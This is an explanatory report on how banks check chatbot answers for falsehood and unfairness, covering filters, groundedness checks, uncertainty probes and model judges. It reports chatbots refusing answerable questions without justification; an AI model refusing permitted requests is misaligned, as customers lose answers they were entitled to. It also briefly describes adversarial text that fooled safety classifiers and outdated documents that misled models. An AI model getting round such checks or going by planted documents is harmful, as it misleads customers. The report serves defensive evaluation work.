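# Automated filters and human review for accurate and fair chatbot answers in regulated services

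## How does a regulated firm's chatbot answer, and where can the answer be checked?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language, usually in a firm's app or on its website. Banks, insurers and other regulated firms (businesses that need a licence and must follow official rules on how they treat customers) use chatbots for enquiries that would otherwise go to a call centre. Cora, the chatbot of the British bank NatWest, handled 12.9 million conversations with retail customers in 2025, or about 35,000 a day, according to NatWest Group's *Succeeding with customers through tech, data and AI*.

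At that scale some answers will be wrong, and some customers may get worse answers than others. Few firms could pay people to read every answer before it goes out. Most firms use automated filters (software that scores an answer and then passes, blocks or flags it), manual review (a person checks the answer before or after the customer sees it), or both. Both kinds of check miss errors, and which errors a check can catch depends a lot on where in the process it happens.

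### From question to answer

Suppose a customer asks a lender's chatbot, "what's the fee if I pay off my mortgage early?" Many newer chatbots use a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to generate new text a word or part of a word at a time. The text it learned from is unlikely to include this lender's current fee, so the lender's software first searches its documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

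*Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how questions are answered at Ryt Bank, a licensed Malaysian bank that built its service around a chat window. The system first screens the customer's message for abuse, such as attempts to extract its internal instructions or someone else's data. It then sorts the message by purpose, such as a payment, an account enquiry or a general question about products. A question about a standard fee would count as general. Next, the model rewrites the question so that it makes sense on its own. If the customer had been discussing a five-year fixed-rate loan and then typed "and if I pay it off early?", the rewritten version would name the loan. The software converts this version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds stored passages with similar numbers, and ranks those passages again by relevance. The model receives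 the best passages and generates the answer.

The instructions that accompany the passages also matter. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) also uses the early-repayment question as an example of what a bank's assistant must handle. Its model, from the banking software vendor Backbase, is instructed to answer only from the numbered passages, cite the ones it uses, and reply "I don't know" if none is relevant. The researchers tested it on 258 questions from three institutions. Each question came with five passages, of which one or two were relevant, and for some questions no passage held the answer. The model declined to answer 12% of the questions. The same model before its banking training declined 4.3%, and OpenAI's older general-purpose GPT-4.1 declined 20.2%.

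It is hard to set how often a chatbot should decline to answer, because declining too seldom means answering some questions without evidence, and declining too often means turning away customers whose answer was in the documents. When Katerenchuk and colleagues compared training methods, only 56% of their best version's refusals were correct.

The last step is delivering the answer. On a single graphics card, the first words appeared after 0.14 seconds and the full answer after 0.57 seconds, at a cost of about a tenth of a US cent. A chatbot can show the words as the model generates them, but a firm that wants to check the whole answer first has to wait until it is complete before showing any of it.

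### Approved answers and generated answers

Bank of America's assistant, Erica, uses an older method. Executives explain in American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people* that Erica matches each question to one of more than 700 "intents", which are answers or procedures that staff have prepared. Customers whose questions match the same intent get the same prepared answer. If no intent fits, Erica suggests related topics or offers a member of staff.

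In this arrangement, people check the answers before the conversation starts. This rules out invented text, but the software can still match a question to the wrong entry or supply an outdated one. The arrangement also requires upkeep. According to Bank of America's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025), the system has gone through more than 75,000 updates since its launch in 2018, or more than 25 a day. A fixed library also handles unforeseen questions poorly.

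Generated answers are more flexible. IBM, which supplied the technology, says in a promotional page, *AI-led answers, empathy-led service*, that NatWest's original Cora pointed customers to an existing page on their subject, while the later Cora+ retrieves the material and answers in the chat. A single chatbot can combine the two methods. NatWest Group reports that the number of customer journeys in Cora that use generated text rose from four to 21 during 2025.

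Banks disagree about whether the flexibility of language-model chatbots is worth the risk of wrong answers. Hari Gopalkrishnan, Bank of America's technology chief, told American Banker that giving customers wrong information even 2% of the time would be unacceptable. The magazine reported in January 2026 that, for this reason, US banks were not yet offering language-model assistants to customers. That was probably too sweeping for American finance as a whole. Katerenchuk and colleagues analysed customers' questions from 2025 to their model at a large US credit union, and they count more than 40 financial institutions that use it. *Singapore banks up AI game in apps with expenses tracking* (Chee, 2026) reports that Trust Bank, DBS and OCBC have been giving their retail apps chatbots that take free-form questions.

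A firm can also have the model answer an employee, who then answers the customer. More than 18,000 Bank of America employees use EricaAssist, which now gives them generated guidance in under three seconds while the customer is on the line. Bank of America (2026) credits the tool with cutting nearly a minute from the average call.

### False answers and unfair ones

An answer is false if it is untrue, or misleading because of what it omits, on a point that matters to the customer. In a hypothetical mortgage, the lender charges 3% of any sum repaid early during the fixed-rate period, but lets customers repay up to 10% of the balance each year without charge.

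"The fee is 1%" is a wrong fact. If the fee was 2% until last month and the old price list is still among the chatbot's documents, "The fee is 2%" is an outdated fact. This error is harder to catch because the answer matches the passage that the model received. Its groundedness, the degree to which the documents given to the model support it, is complete, so a check that compares answers with documents will pass it.

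An answer can mislead by omission even if every word in it is true. One sample answer in Katerenchuk and colleagues' instructions tells a customer how to earn 2.5% on savings (keep more than $5,000 in the account) and adds that fees apply after six withdrawals a month. Without the fee warning, the answer would still be accurate, but a customer who relied on it and withdrew money twice a week would be charged fees.

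Advice can be unsuitable even when its figures are correct. For example, using savings to clear a mortgage may be a bad idea for a customer who has no other money for emergencies. Suitability depends on the customer's circumstances, which no product document contains. Regulators also attach separate duties to advice.

Much of the technical literature deals with a narrower problem, hallucination, in which a language model makes a statement that neither its sources nor the facts support. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare breakdown from a working financial service in South Korea. Specialists examined 434 answers that assessors had marked as faulty and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, which in this study meant departures from the retrieved documents or the earlier conversation. The largest group, 73 answers, contained invented details. Another 65 answered questions that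 the retrieved passages did not cover. Only 22 gave a wrong number, perhaps the easiest mistake to picture and check.

Unfair treatment means giving one group of customers worse answers, refusals or offers than others in the same position. Suppose two customers with the invented mortgage both ask about early repayment. One writes standard English and gets the fee, the free allowance and a worked example. The other writes English as a recent immigrant might and gets the mortgage team's telephone number and opening hours. The second reply is accurate, but it is also unfair if the chatbot regularly gives such replies to people who write that way. A reviewer who saw only the second conversation could not tell whether it was unfair.

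The risk is plausible because a chatbot must first make sense of how people write. Chua and colleagues trained the message-sorting component of Ryt Bank's system on about 100,000 examples of the typos, slang and mixed languages that Malaysian customers use. They warn that the system may be less robust outside the languages and rules they developed it for.

### Points of control

A firm can intervene at six points in the life of an answer. The main difference in cost is whether it grows with the number of answers.

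| Point of control | Delay for the customer | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of source documents | None | Grows with the number of documents and changes to them |
| Tests before launch | None per answer, though the launch comes later | Expert time before launch and after each major change |
| Filter before delivery | Typically a fraction of a second to a few seconds | Little per answer; staff must set it up and tune it |
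| Person before delivery | Minutes or longer | Staff time for every answer |
| Escalation to staff | The wait for a free employee | One staff conversation per case |
| Sampling after delivery | None | As much as the firm chooses to spend |

Document approval is the natural stage at which to stop outdated facts, because most later checks assume the documents are correct. This work has to be repeated as well. American Banker reports that Merrill, Bank of America's wealth management arm, has a library of about 10,000 answers for its staff, and that it refreshes the library every year and updates it in between.

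Before launch, firms can test the chatbot on questions with known answers. Chua and colleagues used 2,000 conversations that a language model drafted and banking experts corrected. Firms can add red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad answers. All such tests cover only the questions somebody thought to include. Katerenchuk and colleagues acknowledge that their test leans towards common retail queries and leaves rare cases underexplored. A limited release partly addresses this problem because real customers ask unusual questions. In early 2026, NatWest Group planned to open a new assistant within Cora to 25,000 customers first.

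The last automatic check on an answer is a filter that runs before delivery. A group of large banks drew up the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) with support from the city's financial regulator. It distinguishes filters that search for set phrases, compute a score, or use a second language model. The third kind is a form of model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. If the filter flags an answer, the system can refuse the question, generate a new answer or add a caution. If the second model is about as quick and cheap as the one that Katerenchuk and colleagues built, it would roughly double the wait to a little over a second and cost around $50 a day for 50,000 answers.

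Human review costs far more than automated filtering. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes to read an answer and compare it with its sources. Checking 50,000 answers a day would then take about 1,670 hours, or some 240 people working seven hours each, and customers in a live chat would have to wait for them. Human review before delivery is therefore realistic only for a small share of answers, or where an employee is already talking to the customer. The Association of Banks in Singapore advises banks to match the degree of supervision to the risk, with occasional checks for a chatbot that directs people to forms and comprehensive checks for one that approves reimbursements.

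Strictly, "human in the loop" means that a person approves each answer or decision before it takes effect. "Human on the loop" means that a person monitors the system and can step in. Banks use "human in the loop" loosely, so it helps to check who the person is and what they do. At Ryt Bank, the person is the customer, who must confirm a payment before the bank sends it. The Singapore handbook extends the term to inspecting samples.

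Escalation is the transfer of an answer or a whole conversation to a member of staff. It can happen when a filter flags a problem, the chatbot fails to answer or the customer requests it. Escalation is common. At the credit union that Katerenchuk and colleagues studied, 13.7% of queries remained unresolved with the new model, and the chatbot for Bank of America's corporate clients settles only about 43% of enquiries without a person. The handover can be smooth. Erica, for example, passes the transcript to the employee, and the customer does not have to prove their identity again.

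Checking a sample of answers after delivery doesn't delay customers, and it can reveal faults that every earlier check missed. It comes too late for a customer who has already acted on the answer, unless the firm sends a correction, as the Singapore handbook recommends for serious cases. Bank of America combines a model judge with human sampling, according to *Bank of America’s Hari Gopalkrishnan on AI, Innovation, and the Customer Experience*, an interview by SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade body.

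### Why most flags are false alarms

In an illustrative case, a bank's chatbot gives 50,000 answers a day, of which 1,000 (2%) are false and 49,000 are good. The bank's filter catches 80% of the false answers (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones (its false-positive rate).

The filter flags 800 of the 1,000 false answers and lets the other 200 through to customers. It also flags 5% of the 49,000 good answers, or 2,450. Of the 3,250 flagged answers, 800 are false, so the filter's precision, the share of flagged answers that are false, is about 25%. Reviewing all the flagged answers at two minutes each would occupy about 15 people.

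These figures can look contradictory, since a filter that wrongly flags only one good answer in 20 sounds quite exact. But there are 49 good answers for every false one, so a small percentage of the good answers outnumbers a large percentage of the false ones. With *p* for the share of answers that are false, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

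If 20% of answers were false, the same filter would have a precision of 80%. If only 0.5% were false, its precision would fall to about 7%. So as a chatbot improves, a larger share of the answers the filter sends to reviewers are false alarms, even though the filter is no worse.

By the same arithmetic, a detector's precision can be much higher in a published test than in use. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash from 2025, the best general-purpose model that Cho and colleagues tried as a detector, had a recall of 84% and a precision of 88% in a test where half the answers were false. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 11%. If the model had the same recall and false-positive rate on the example bank's traffic, where false answers are much rarer, its precision would be about 13%.

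A firm can partly choose its filter's recall and false-positive rate. Many filters score each answer for how likely it is to be false and stop any answer that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more false answers but also more good ones. The middle row below shows the running example, and the other two rows give invented figures for the same filter at different thresholds.

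| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | False answers flagged | Good answers flagged | Precision | False answers let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90% | 12% | 900 | 5,880 | 13% | 100 |
| Running example | 80% | 5% | 800 | 2,450 | 25% | 200 |
| Higher | 60% | 1% | 600 | 490 | 55% | 400 |

An assumed error rate of 2% is closer to what one bank is willing to accept than to a typical measured rate. Published figures vary widely. Chua and colleagues report hallucinations in fewer than 1.5% of cases in the logs of Ryt Bank, which tolerates up to 2% in answers to general questions and 0.5% where money moves. In the Korean field test, assessors marked 960 of 2,265 answers as faulty in some way, and Cho and colleagues estimate from the share of confirmed cases that about 21.9% of all answers were hallucinations. Their count includes some wrongful refusals, which are not false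 answers in the sense used here, but these made up only about 5% of the confirmed cases. More of the gap may come from how thoroughly each team checked. Human assessors evaluated every answer in the Korean sample, while Chua and colleagues do not explain how they identified hallucinations in the logs, and any errors that nobody noticed would be missing from their count.

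## How do automated filters find false statements, and what do they miss?

A filter's recall and false-positive rate depend largely on what it compares an answer with. The simplest filters check only the answer's wording. Others compare the answer with the firm's documents or rules, measure how uncertain the chatbot's model was, or submit the answer to a second model. These methods differ widely in cost, and each misses some errors however carefully the firm tunes it.

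### Word rules and safety classifiers

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words or patterns. A bank might block any answer that contains "guaranteed return". Checking the list takes almost no time or computing power, and staff can see exactly why the filter stopped an answer. But the filter checks wording, not meaning, so it would stop the accurate sentence "shares offer no guaranteed return" and let the false sentence "you can't lose money on shares" through.

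Firms also screen customers' messages, and crude screening can make mistakes there too. In January 2025, the financial technology commentator David Birch posted a screenshot of a chat with a bot at Virgin Money, a British bank. He had asked about merging two Virgin Money savings accounts, and the bot replied, "Please don't use words like that", apparently because it classed the bank's own name as offensive. Hogg (2025), in *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*, reports that this was an older bot with basic language processing, and that the bank removed it. Virgin Money said that the error involved more than a rule about a single word, but gave no details.

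Safety classifiers are models that have learned from many examples to recognise harmful text, so they do not depend on exact words. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 of them in eight fields. For finance, they took rules from official guidance on matters such as fraud, insider trading and money laundering. They then used language models to generate text that broke each rule, along with harmless text on the same subjects.

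In finance, ten of the 19 classifiers caught fewer than half of the violations, and two widely available products, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and OpenAI's text moderation tool, caught practically none. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail caught 53%. The best overall, a small version of IBM's Granite Guardian, caught 86% with few false alarms. A larger version of Granite Guardian did slightly worse and was easy to fool. When Kang and colleagues added text designed to mislead the classifiers, the larger version let through 84% of a set of financial violations that it had previously caught.

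A firm therefore can't assume that a general safety product covers financial misconduct. A good score on this test also wouldn't show that a classifier can find false answers. For example, the false statement "The early repayment fee is 1%" is harmless in tone and breaks no conduct rule, so a filter can only detect the error by checking the statement against another source.

### Comparing an answer with its sources

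If the chatbot answers from retrieved documents, the filter can compare the answer with them. The crudest way is to count shared wording. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, did this for 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about US company filings, each pair with one faithful and one hallucinated answer. They measured the share of each answer's three-word sequences that also appeared in the filing. The median share was 55% for the faithful answers and 34% for the hallucinated ones.

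Despite that gap, a quarter of the faithful answers scored 15% or less, lower than most of the hallucinated ones, because they paraphrased the filing. A threshold that stopped most hallucinations would stop these faithful answers too. The gap also shrank when Chen and colleagues had a model create false answers by altering correct ones, since an answer with one wrong figure still repeats most of its source. On average, the altered answers shared 27% of their sequences with the filing, against 32% for answers that turned out to be accurate.

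Looking up individual values has the same weakness. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) examined the values that AI agents enter into other software. More than half of the invented values appeared earlier in the conversation, but not as the value the software required. Similarly, a bank's fee table may well contain "1%", but as the fee for something else.

A groundedness check compares meanings, usually one claim at a time. Suppose the hypothetical mortgage's 3% charge applies only to the amount above the 10% free allowance, and the chatbot tells a customer who owes $200,000: "You can repay 10% a year for free. Above that the charge is 3%, so repaying $50,000 will cost you $1,500."

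Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, describe a system for company filings that would handle such an answer in four steps:

1. It splits the answer into claims and sorts them by type. Here there are two stated figures (10% and 3%) and one calculated figure ($1,500).
2. It looks for the passage or table cell that bears on each claim.
3. It classes each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
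4. For a calculated figure, it picks a formula from a library of 47, finds the inputs in the documents and repeats the calculation, with a tolerance of 0.5% for rounding.

The first two claims would pass. The third would fail, because $20,000 of the repayment is free and 3% of the other $30,000 is $900. The calculation step matters because every input to the wrong sum appears in the documents, so a check that only compares text could easily accept the result. The library covers company accounts, so a lender would have to add its own formula.

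The system caught 90% of the false claims, with 93% precision, in 1,200 answers that financial experts had labelled claim by claim. Five older methods caught between 74% and 79%, with precision between 69% and 81%. Guo and colleagues built both the system and the test, so an outside test might show a smaller lead. The system is affordable at about $0.003 per question, or $150 a day for 50,000 answers. It completes 95% of its answers within 3.8 seconds, a wait that a customer would notice.

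The system is worse at catching wrong numbers that are close to the true ones. Its recall fell to 71% for figures within 5% of the true value, which would include a charge of 3.1% in place of 3%. About half of its false alarms came from hedged wording such as "approximately", and another third from figures that a company had later restated. Guo and colleagues also ran a four-week pilot with 24 analysts, who reported 27 missed hallucinations in 1,847 questions. More than half involved calculations whose inputs were not in the retrieved passages. The real number of misses may be higher, because analysts could report only the ones they noticed.

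Accuracy scores for single claims can make a filter look better than it is if it has to pass or block whole answers. If a filter wrongly flags 5% of good claims, and its mistakes are independent, an answer with five good claims has a 23% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. A firm comparing products needs to know whether a vendor's error rate is per claim or per answer.

Conversations are also difficult to check, because much of what a helpful chatbot says has no source. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) tested two existing detectors on 115 conversations between legal experts and a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on their legal rights. Both detectors caught at least 97% of the hallucinations, but their precision was only 28% and 31%. The detectors flagged polite offers of help, questions to the customer and common-sense remarks, none of which appear in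 a legal document. One of them was a version of Vectara's HHEM, which had a precision of 79% in Guo and colleagues' test on financial documents. A detector's score on written questions about filings may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it will do in a chat.

To deal with this, Anaokar and colleagues built a detector that retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot did and adds a summary of the earlier conversation. A language model then lists the suspect statements and rates each for severity from 1 to 5, and the detector drops everything below 4. This raised precision to about 54%, so nearly half of the detector's flags were still wrong. For example, it flagged an email address that the user had supplied earlier. Recall was 81% or 94%, depending on the underlying model. It missed an invented street address for an Air India office, which looked like any other address. The detector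 also processes about 2.5 times as much text as the chatbot itself, so it is better suited to checking answers after delivery than during a live chat.

A groundedness check cannot detect omissions, because it only tests what the answer contains. If the mortgage chatbot replies "The charge is 3%" without mentioning the free allowance, the filter will not flag the omission unless the firm adds a separate check for completeness.

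### Why outdated documents get through

A groundedness check passes an outdated fact if the document it came from is still in use. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested whether outdated documents mislead models, using 317 cases in medicine, law, software and online platforms' policies where the official position had changed. They selected the questions that a model answered correctly without any documents, then gave it one genuine but outdated document. This overturned 30% of the correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model (two families of models that anyone can download). When the instructions also told the model to follow the document, the shares rose to 66% and 75%. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.5 did no better in medicine, where an outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers.

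None of these cases came from banking, but the effect of the instructions is worrying for banks. Telling a chatbot to answer only from the retrieved passages, as the vendor Backbase does, is a standard way to prevent invented answers, but it probably also makes the chatbot more likely to follow outdated passages. A bank's chatbot is at a further disadvantage because it usually has only the bank's documents to go on, while the models in the test had learned the right answer in training.

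The models' answers changed little when Ahmed and colleagues changed only the date of the question. They tested this in 50 cases, each using the same document with one date when it was valid and another when it was out of date. When the text included an explicit end date for the guidance, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and smaller models improved less. Ranking newer documents higher in the search reduced the problem by 5 to 10 percentage points, if the recorded dates were accurate. For a bank, this suggests giving each document an end date and removing it from the search when it expires, rather than relying on a filter to detect outdated guidance.

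### Checking answers against formal rules

Some product terms are precise enough for software to check an answer by logical deduction. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes such a check, sold by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. A language model converts a firm's policy document into variables and logical rules, which the firm's staff review and test. For the example mortgage, the variables might include the balance, the sum repaid this year and whether the fixed-rate period is still running. One rule would be that there is no charge if the sum repaid is at most 10% of the balance.

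When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the exchange into values for these variables. A logic program then checks whether the values are consistent with the rules. If the chatbot tells a customer that repaying 8% of the balance will incur a charge, the program can prove that this contradicts the policy and identify the rule. It can also report conditions that the answer left out, which an ordinary groundedness check would miss. For example, "There is no charge" might be true only if the customer has not already used up this year's allowance.

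The proof is reliable only if the rules and the translation into logic are correct. The software doesn't check anything that no variable covers. In AWS's own example, a student wants to hand in homework late with a fake doctor's note, and the check may accept this if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. A language model translates the text into logic, so the translation can be wrong even if the deduction that follows is flawless. And if staff wrote the rules from an outdated price list, the check will approve outdated prices.

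The check works only in US English and needs the complete answer. It adds a delay that grows with the number of variables. It reports its findings but doesn't block anything, so the firm must write software to handle them.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This is a vendor's best case, and it concerns correct answers, so a bank cannot tell from it what share of false answers would pass. In a later notice, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), AWS acknowledges that results depend on how well the customer defines the policy. The method seems best suited to questions with a few fixed conditions, such as eligibility or fees, and of little use for open-ended explanations.

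### Signs of uncertainty in the model

Other filters need no documents or rules, because they look for signs that the model was unsure of its answer. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks from the likely ones. Engineers can use this in several ways:

- **Agreement among repeated answers.** The software puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness, and compares the results. If the answers differ, at least some of them are wrong. This is expensive, since eight repeats mean generating eight more answers.
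- **Token probabilities.** The software averages the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, or takes the lowest. This costs almost nothing, but an unusual wording can lower the score of a correct answer.
- **The model's own verdict.** The software shows the model its answer and asks whether it is true or false. The probability of "true" serves as the score. This takes one more pass through the model.
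- **Probes.** As a model processes text, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. A probe is a small statistical formula that estimates from these numbers whether an answer is right. Engineers fit it to answers that they already know to be right or wrong. Using it takes very little computation.

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) compared these methods on financial questions. The study used three open models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They are small by current standards, with 8 or 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The questions came from two benchmarks built from real company filings. FinQA supplied about 6,100 questions written by financial analysts, and TAT-QA supplied 1,138. For each question, the model received an excerpt with a table and had to calculate a figure, such as a percentage change.

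Each model generated one main answer and eight resamples. Wang counted the main answer as confident if all eight resamples matched it. On FinQA, 15% of Llama's confident answers were wrong, as were 19% of Gemma's and 23% of Qwen's. So a model can make the same mistake nine times in a row. The most common cause was a calculation error, in which the model found the right figures in the filing but used them incorrectly.

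Signals that take less computation also do poorly on these confident errors. Wang measured each method by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Among confident FinQA answers, the best of the token probabilities and the model's own verdict scored between 0.55 and 0.62, while the probes scored between 0.70 and 0.77. Part of the probes' score comes from surface features of the text and has little to do with what a model has learned. In a pilot, a probe on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B still reached about 0.63.

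A probe that Wang applied before the model began its answer scored between 0.70 and 0.73. In principle, a firm could therefore send a risky question to a member of staff without generating an answer first.

Wang also calculated how many errors a firm would catch if its reviewers could check only 20% of answers. The table gives the share of all wrong FinQA answers they would catch if each method chose which answers to review. "Combined signals" is a formula that uses both the token probabilities and the model's own verdict.

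| Model | Random choice | Model's own verdict | Combined signals | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20% | 37% | 38% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 36% | 38% | 38% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20% | 32% | 38% | 44% |

All the methods comfortably beat random choice. The probe made a useful improvement on the combined signals for two of the models but none for Llama, whose confidence was already a better guide to its accuracy. The probe's main advantage was in finding confident errors. With the same share of answers reviewed, it caught between 26% and 40% of them, compared with 7% to 23% for the model's own verdict. Even so, every method left more than half of all errors outside the fifth of answers selected for review.

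About two thirds of the Qwen answers that the probe selected were errors, but Qwen got 30% of its FinQA answers wrong. At the example bank's error rate of 2%, a probe with the same recall and false-positive rate would select answers of which about 9% were errors.

The results are hard to apply directly to a customer service chatbot for several reasons. A probe needs access to the model's activations, which a firm has if it runs the model itself but normally lacks if it rents one from a provider. Probes also transferred badly. One fitted to FinQA and applied to TAT-QA, or the reverse, lost between 0.07 and 0.16 in AUROC and usually did worse than the simple signals, so a firm would need labelled examples for each new task. On TAT-QA itself, there were too few confident errors to establish that the probe was better. Both benchmarks consist of single questions that an analyst would ask, with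 numerical answers, whereas customers ask vaguer questions over several messages and the answers are often in prose.

These methods probably miss outdated facts too. A model that copies an old fee from the passage it is given will usually assign that fee a high probability, and will copy the same fee each time.

### A second model as judge

A model judge is the most flexible of the filters. The firm gives a language model the question, the answer and usually the source documents, with instructions on what counts as an error. The judge can assess free text, needs no training examples and can supply a reason for each flag. Each check requires another model call, which can cost anywhere from a small fraction of a cent to more than the original answer did.

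The Korean study by Cho and colleagues is one of the few to test judges on financial conversations. The team had language models build dialogues from Korean financial documents and then plant one error in each. Some errors were minimal edits, such as a changed number or a loosened condition. For others, the team replaced the retrieved passages with similar ones that did not contain the answer. Human annotators reviewed and corrected the results. The final test had 404 faithful and 404 hallucinated examples. The last column below is calculated from the other two columns and this even split.

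| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 91% | 80% | 8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 88% | 84% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 78% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91% | 61% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 78% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 96% | 88% |

Llama had the highest recall only because it flagged nearly everything, including 88% of the good answers. The Qwen models instead missed many hallucinations. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may well do better.

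With training, a small judge outperformed a larger model. Cho and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,624 examples with short explanations. Its accuracy rose from 69% to 90% on a harder version of the task, which also required it to identify refusals and classify them as justified or unjustified. GPT-5 scored 86%. However, the same procedure produced the errors in both the training and test data, so some of this gain might disappear in a live service.

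Refusals remained the weakest area. The large commercial models tended to mark any refusal as an error, even when the passages did not contain the answer. A firm that relied on such a judge could block replies in which its chatbot had correctly declined to answer. Larger Qwen models were better than smaller ones at spotting wrong numbers but hardly better at spotting misused financial terms.

Chen and colleagues found even larger differences between types of error when they tested a judge on company filings. It missed 5% of invented regulatory claims and 7% of wrong numbers, but 38% of errors in reasoning. Unexpectedly, it was also worse at catching answers that were far from the truth than at catching small edits. Its overall accuracy was 80%, but a filter that flagged every answer would have scored about 89%, because that share of the test answers were hallucinated. Chen and colleagues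 raised the accuracy to 96% with new instructions, but they also gave the judge the correct answer to each question, which a filter in a live service would not have.

### Planted errors and real ones

Tests with planted errors show which errors a judge can catch, but not how often a working chatbot makes them. When Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash answer the 404 faithful test questions, 35 of the 808 answers contradicted the sources, added unsupported material or missed the point. More often, the models refused without justification (189 cases) or answered without the necessary evidence (58 cases).

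Their estimate of 21.9% for the deployed Korean service is far higher, but much of it is extrapolation. Experts inspected 434 of the 960 flagged answers and confirmed 51.6% of those as hallucinations, and the team then applied that share to all 960.

This calculation assumes the 434 inspected answers were typical of all the flagged ones, but Cho and colleagues do not explain how they chose them. If none of the other 526 flagged answers were hallucinations, the rate would be 9.9%, and if all of them were, it would be 33.1%. The calculation also assumes the 1,305 unflagged answers contained no hallucinations. If 5% of those answers contained a hallucination that the assessors overlooked, the estimate would rise to about 24.8%. The true rate for that service could therefore be well above or below the published figure, although even the lowest of these values is several times the rate Ryt Bank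 reports.

### Errors that two models share

A judge is useful only if it is right when the chatbot is wrong. A firm cannot assume this, since most language models learn from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had models grade one another on questions with known answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider or family, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers it sometimes marked as wrong. A firm that uses a judge to count errors therefore has to correct the count using answers that people have graded.

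Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, put numbers on the problem. The authors work at the US bank Capital One and at Columbia University. Suppose that one model wrongly accepts a share *p*₁ of false claims and another accepts a share *p*₂. If *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

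If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), both accept only 1% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.25, both accept 3.25%, so the second model misses about a third of the false claims that the first one accepts, rather than a tenth.

Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors of 15 open models, which ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. For some pairs of models, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false. Every true claim in these tests had a false counterpart, so the figure would be lower for a chatbot that is usually right. However, the models assessed fixed claims, and a judge that reads another model's fluent answer may share even more of that model's errors.

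A common precaution is to choose a judge from a different family of models than the chatbot. This reduced the correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but hardly changed the share of false claims that both models accepted. With that probe, the share was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for mixed pairs. With another type of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, mainly because some models were much more accurate than others. A firm would probably gain more by choosing an accurate judge than one from a different family.

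Paying for a better version of the same product may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with cheaper, faster automated graders. The two made many of the same mistakes, even when the researchers used each vendor's higher-priced models. Giving the judge the source documents should help where both models lack the same fact, but it will not help if both misread the same clause or receive the same outdated price list.

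Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without human graders. The firm gives each model a claim and its opposite, such as "the charge applies to repayments above 10%" and "the charge does not apply to repayments above 10%". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so when two models each accept both, the firm has found a shared error without knowing which claim is true. For the models' written verdicts, this exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks like a correct verdict to anyone who does not already know the answer.

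## Can automated filters detect unfair treatment?

A filter that checks one answer at a time can catch unfair treatment only if it is evident in that answer. It can stop a slur, a stereotype such as "women usually prefer safer investments", or a refusal that cites the customer's religion. Most unfair treatment is not evident from a single answer. In the earlier mortgage example, the reply that gave only a telephone number would pass the filter, because it was unfair only compared with the full answer another customer got.

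A firm could instead compare the answers that different groups of customers receive, but this can mislead because groups ask different questions. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) had four language models classify a published set of sentences as hateful or harmless. The models seemed to flag harmless sentences about some groups more often than about others. Most of that gap disappeared when the comparison included only sentences that were identical except for the group named. The full set contained reclaimed slurs (insults that a group has adopted for its own use) for only some groups. Similarly, a bank might find that its chatbot refers older customers to staff more often only because they ask more about inheritance.

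### How a paired test works

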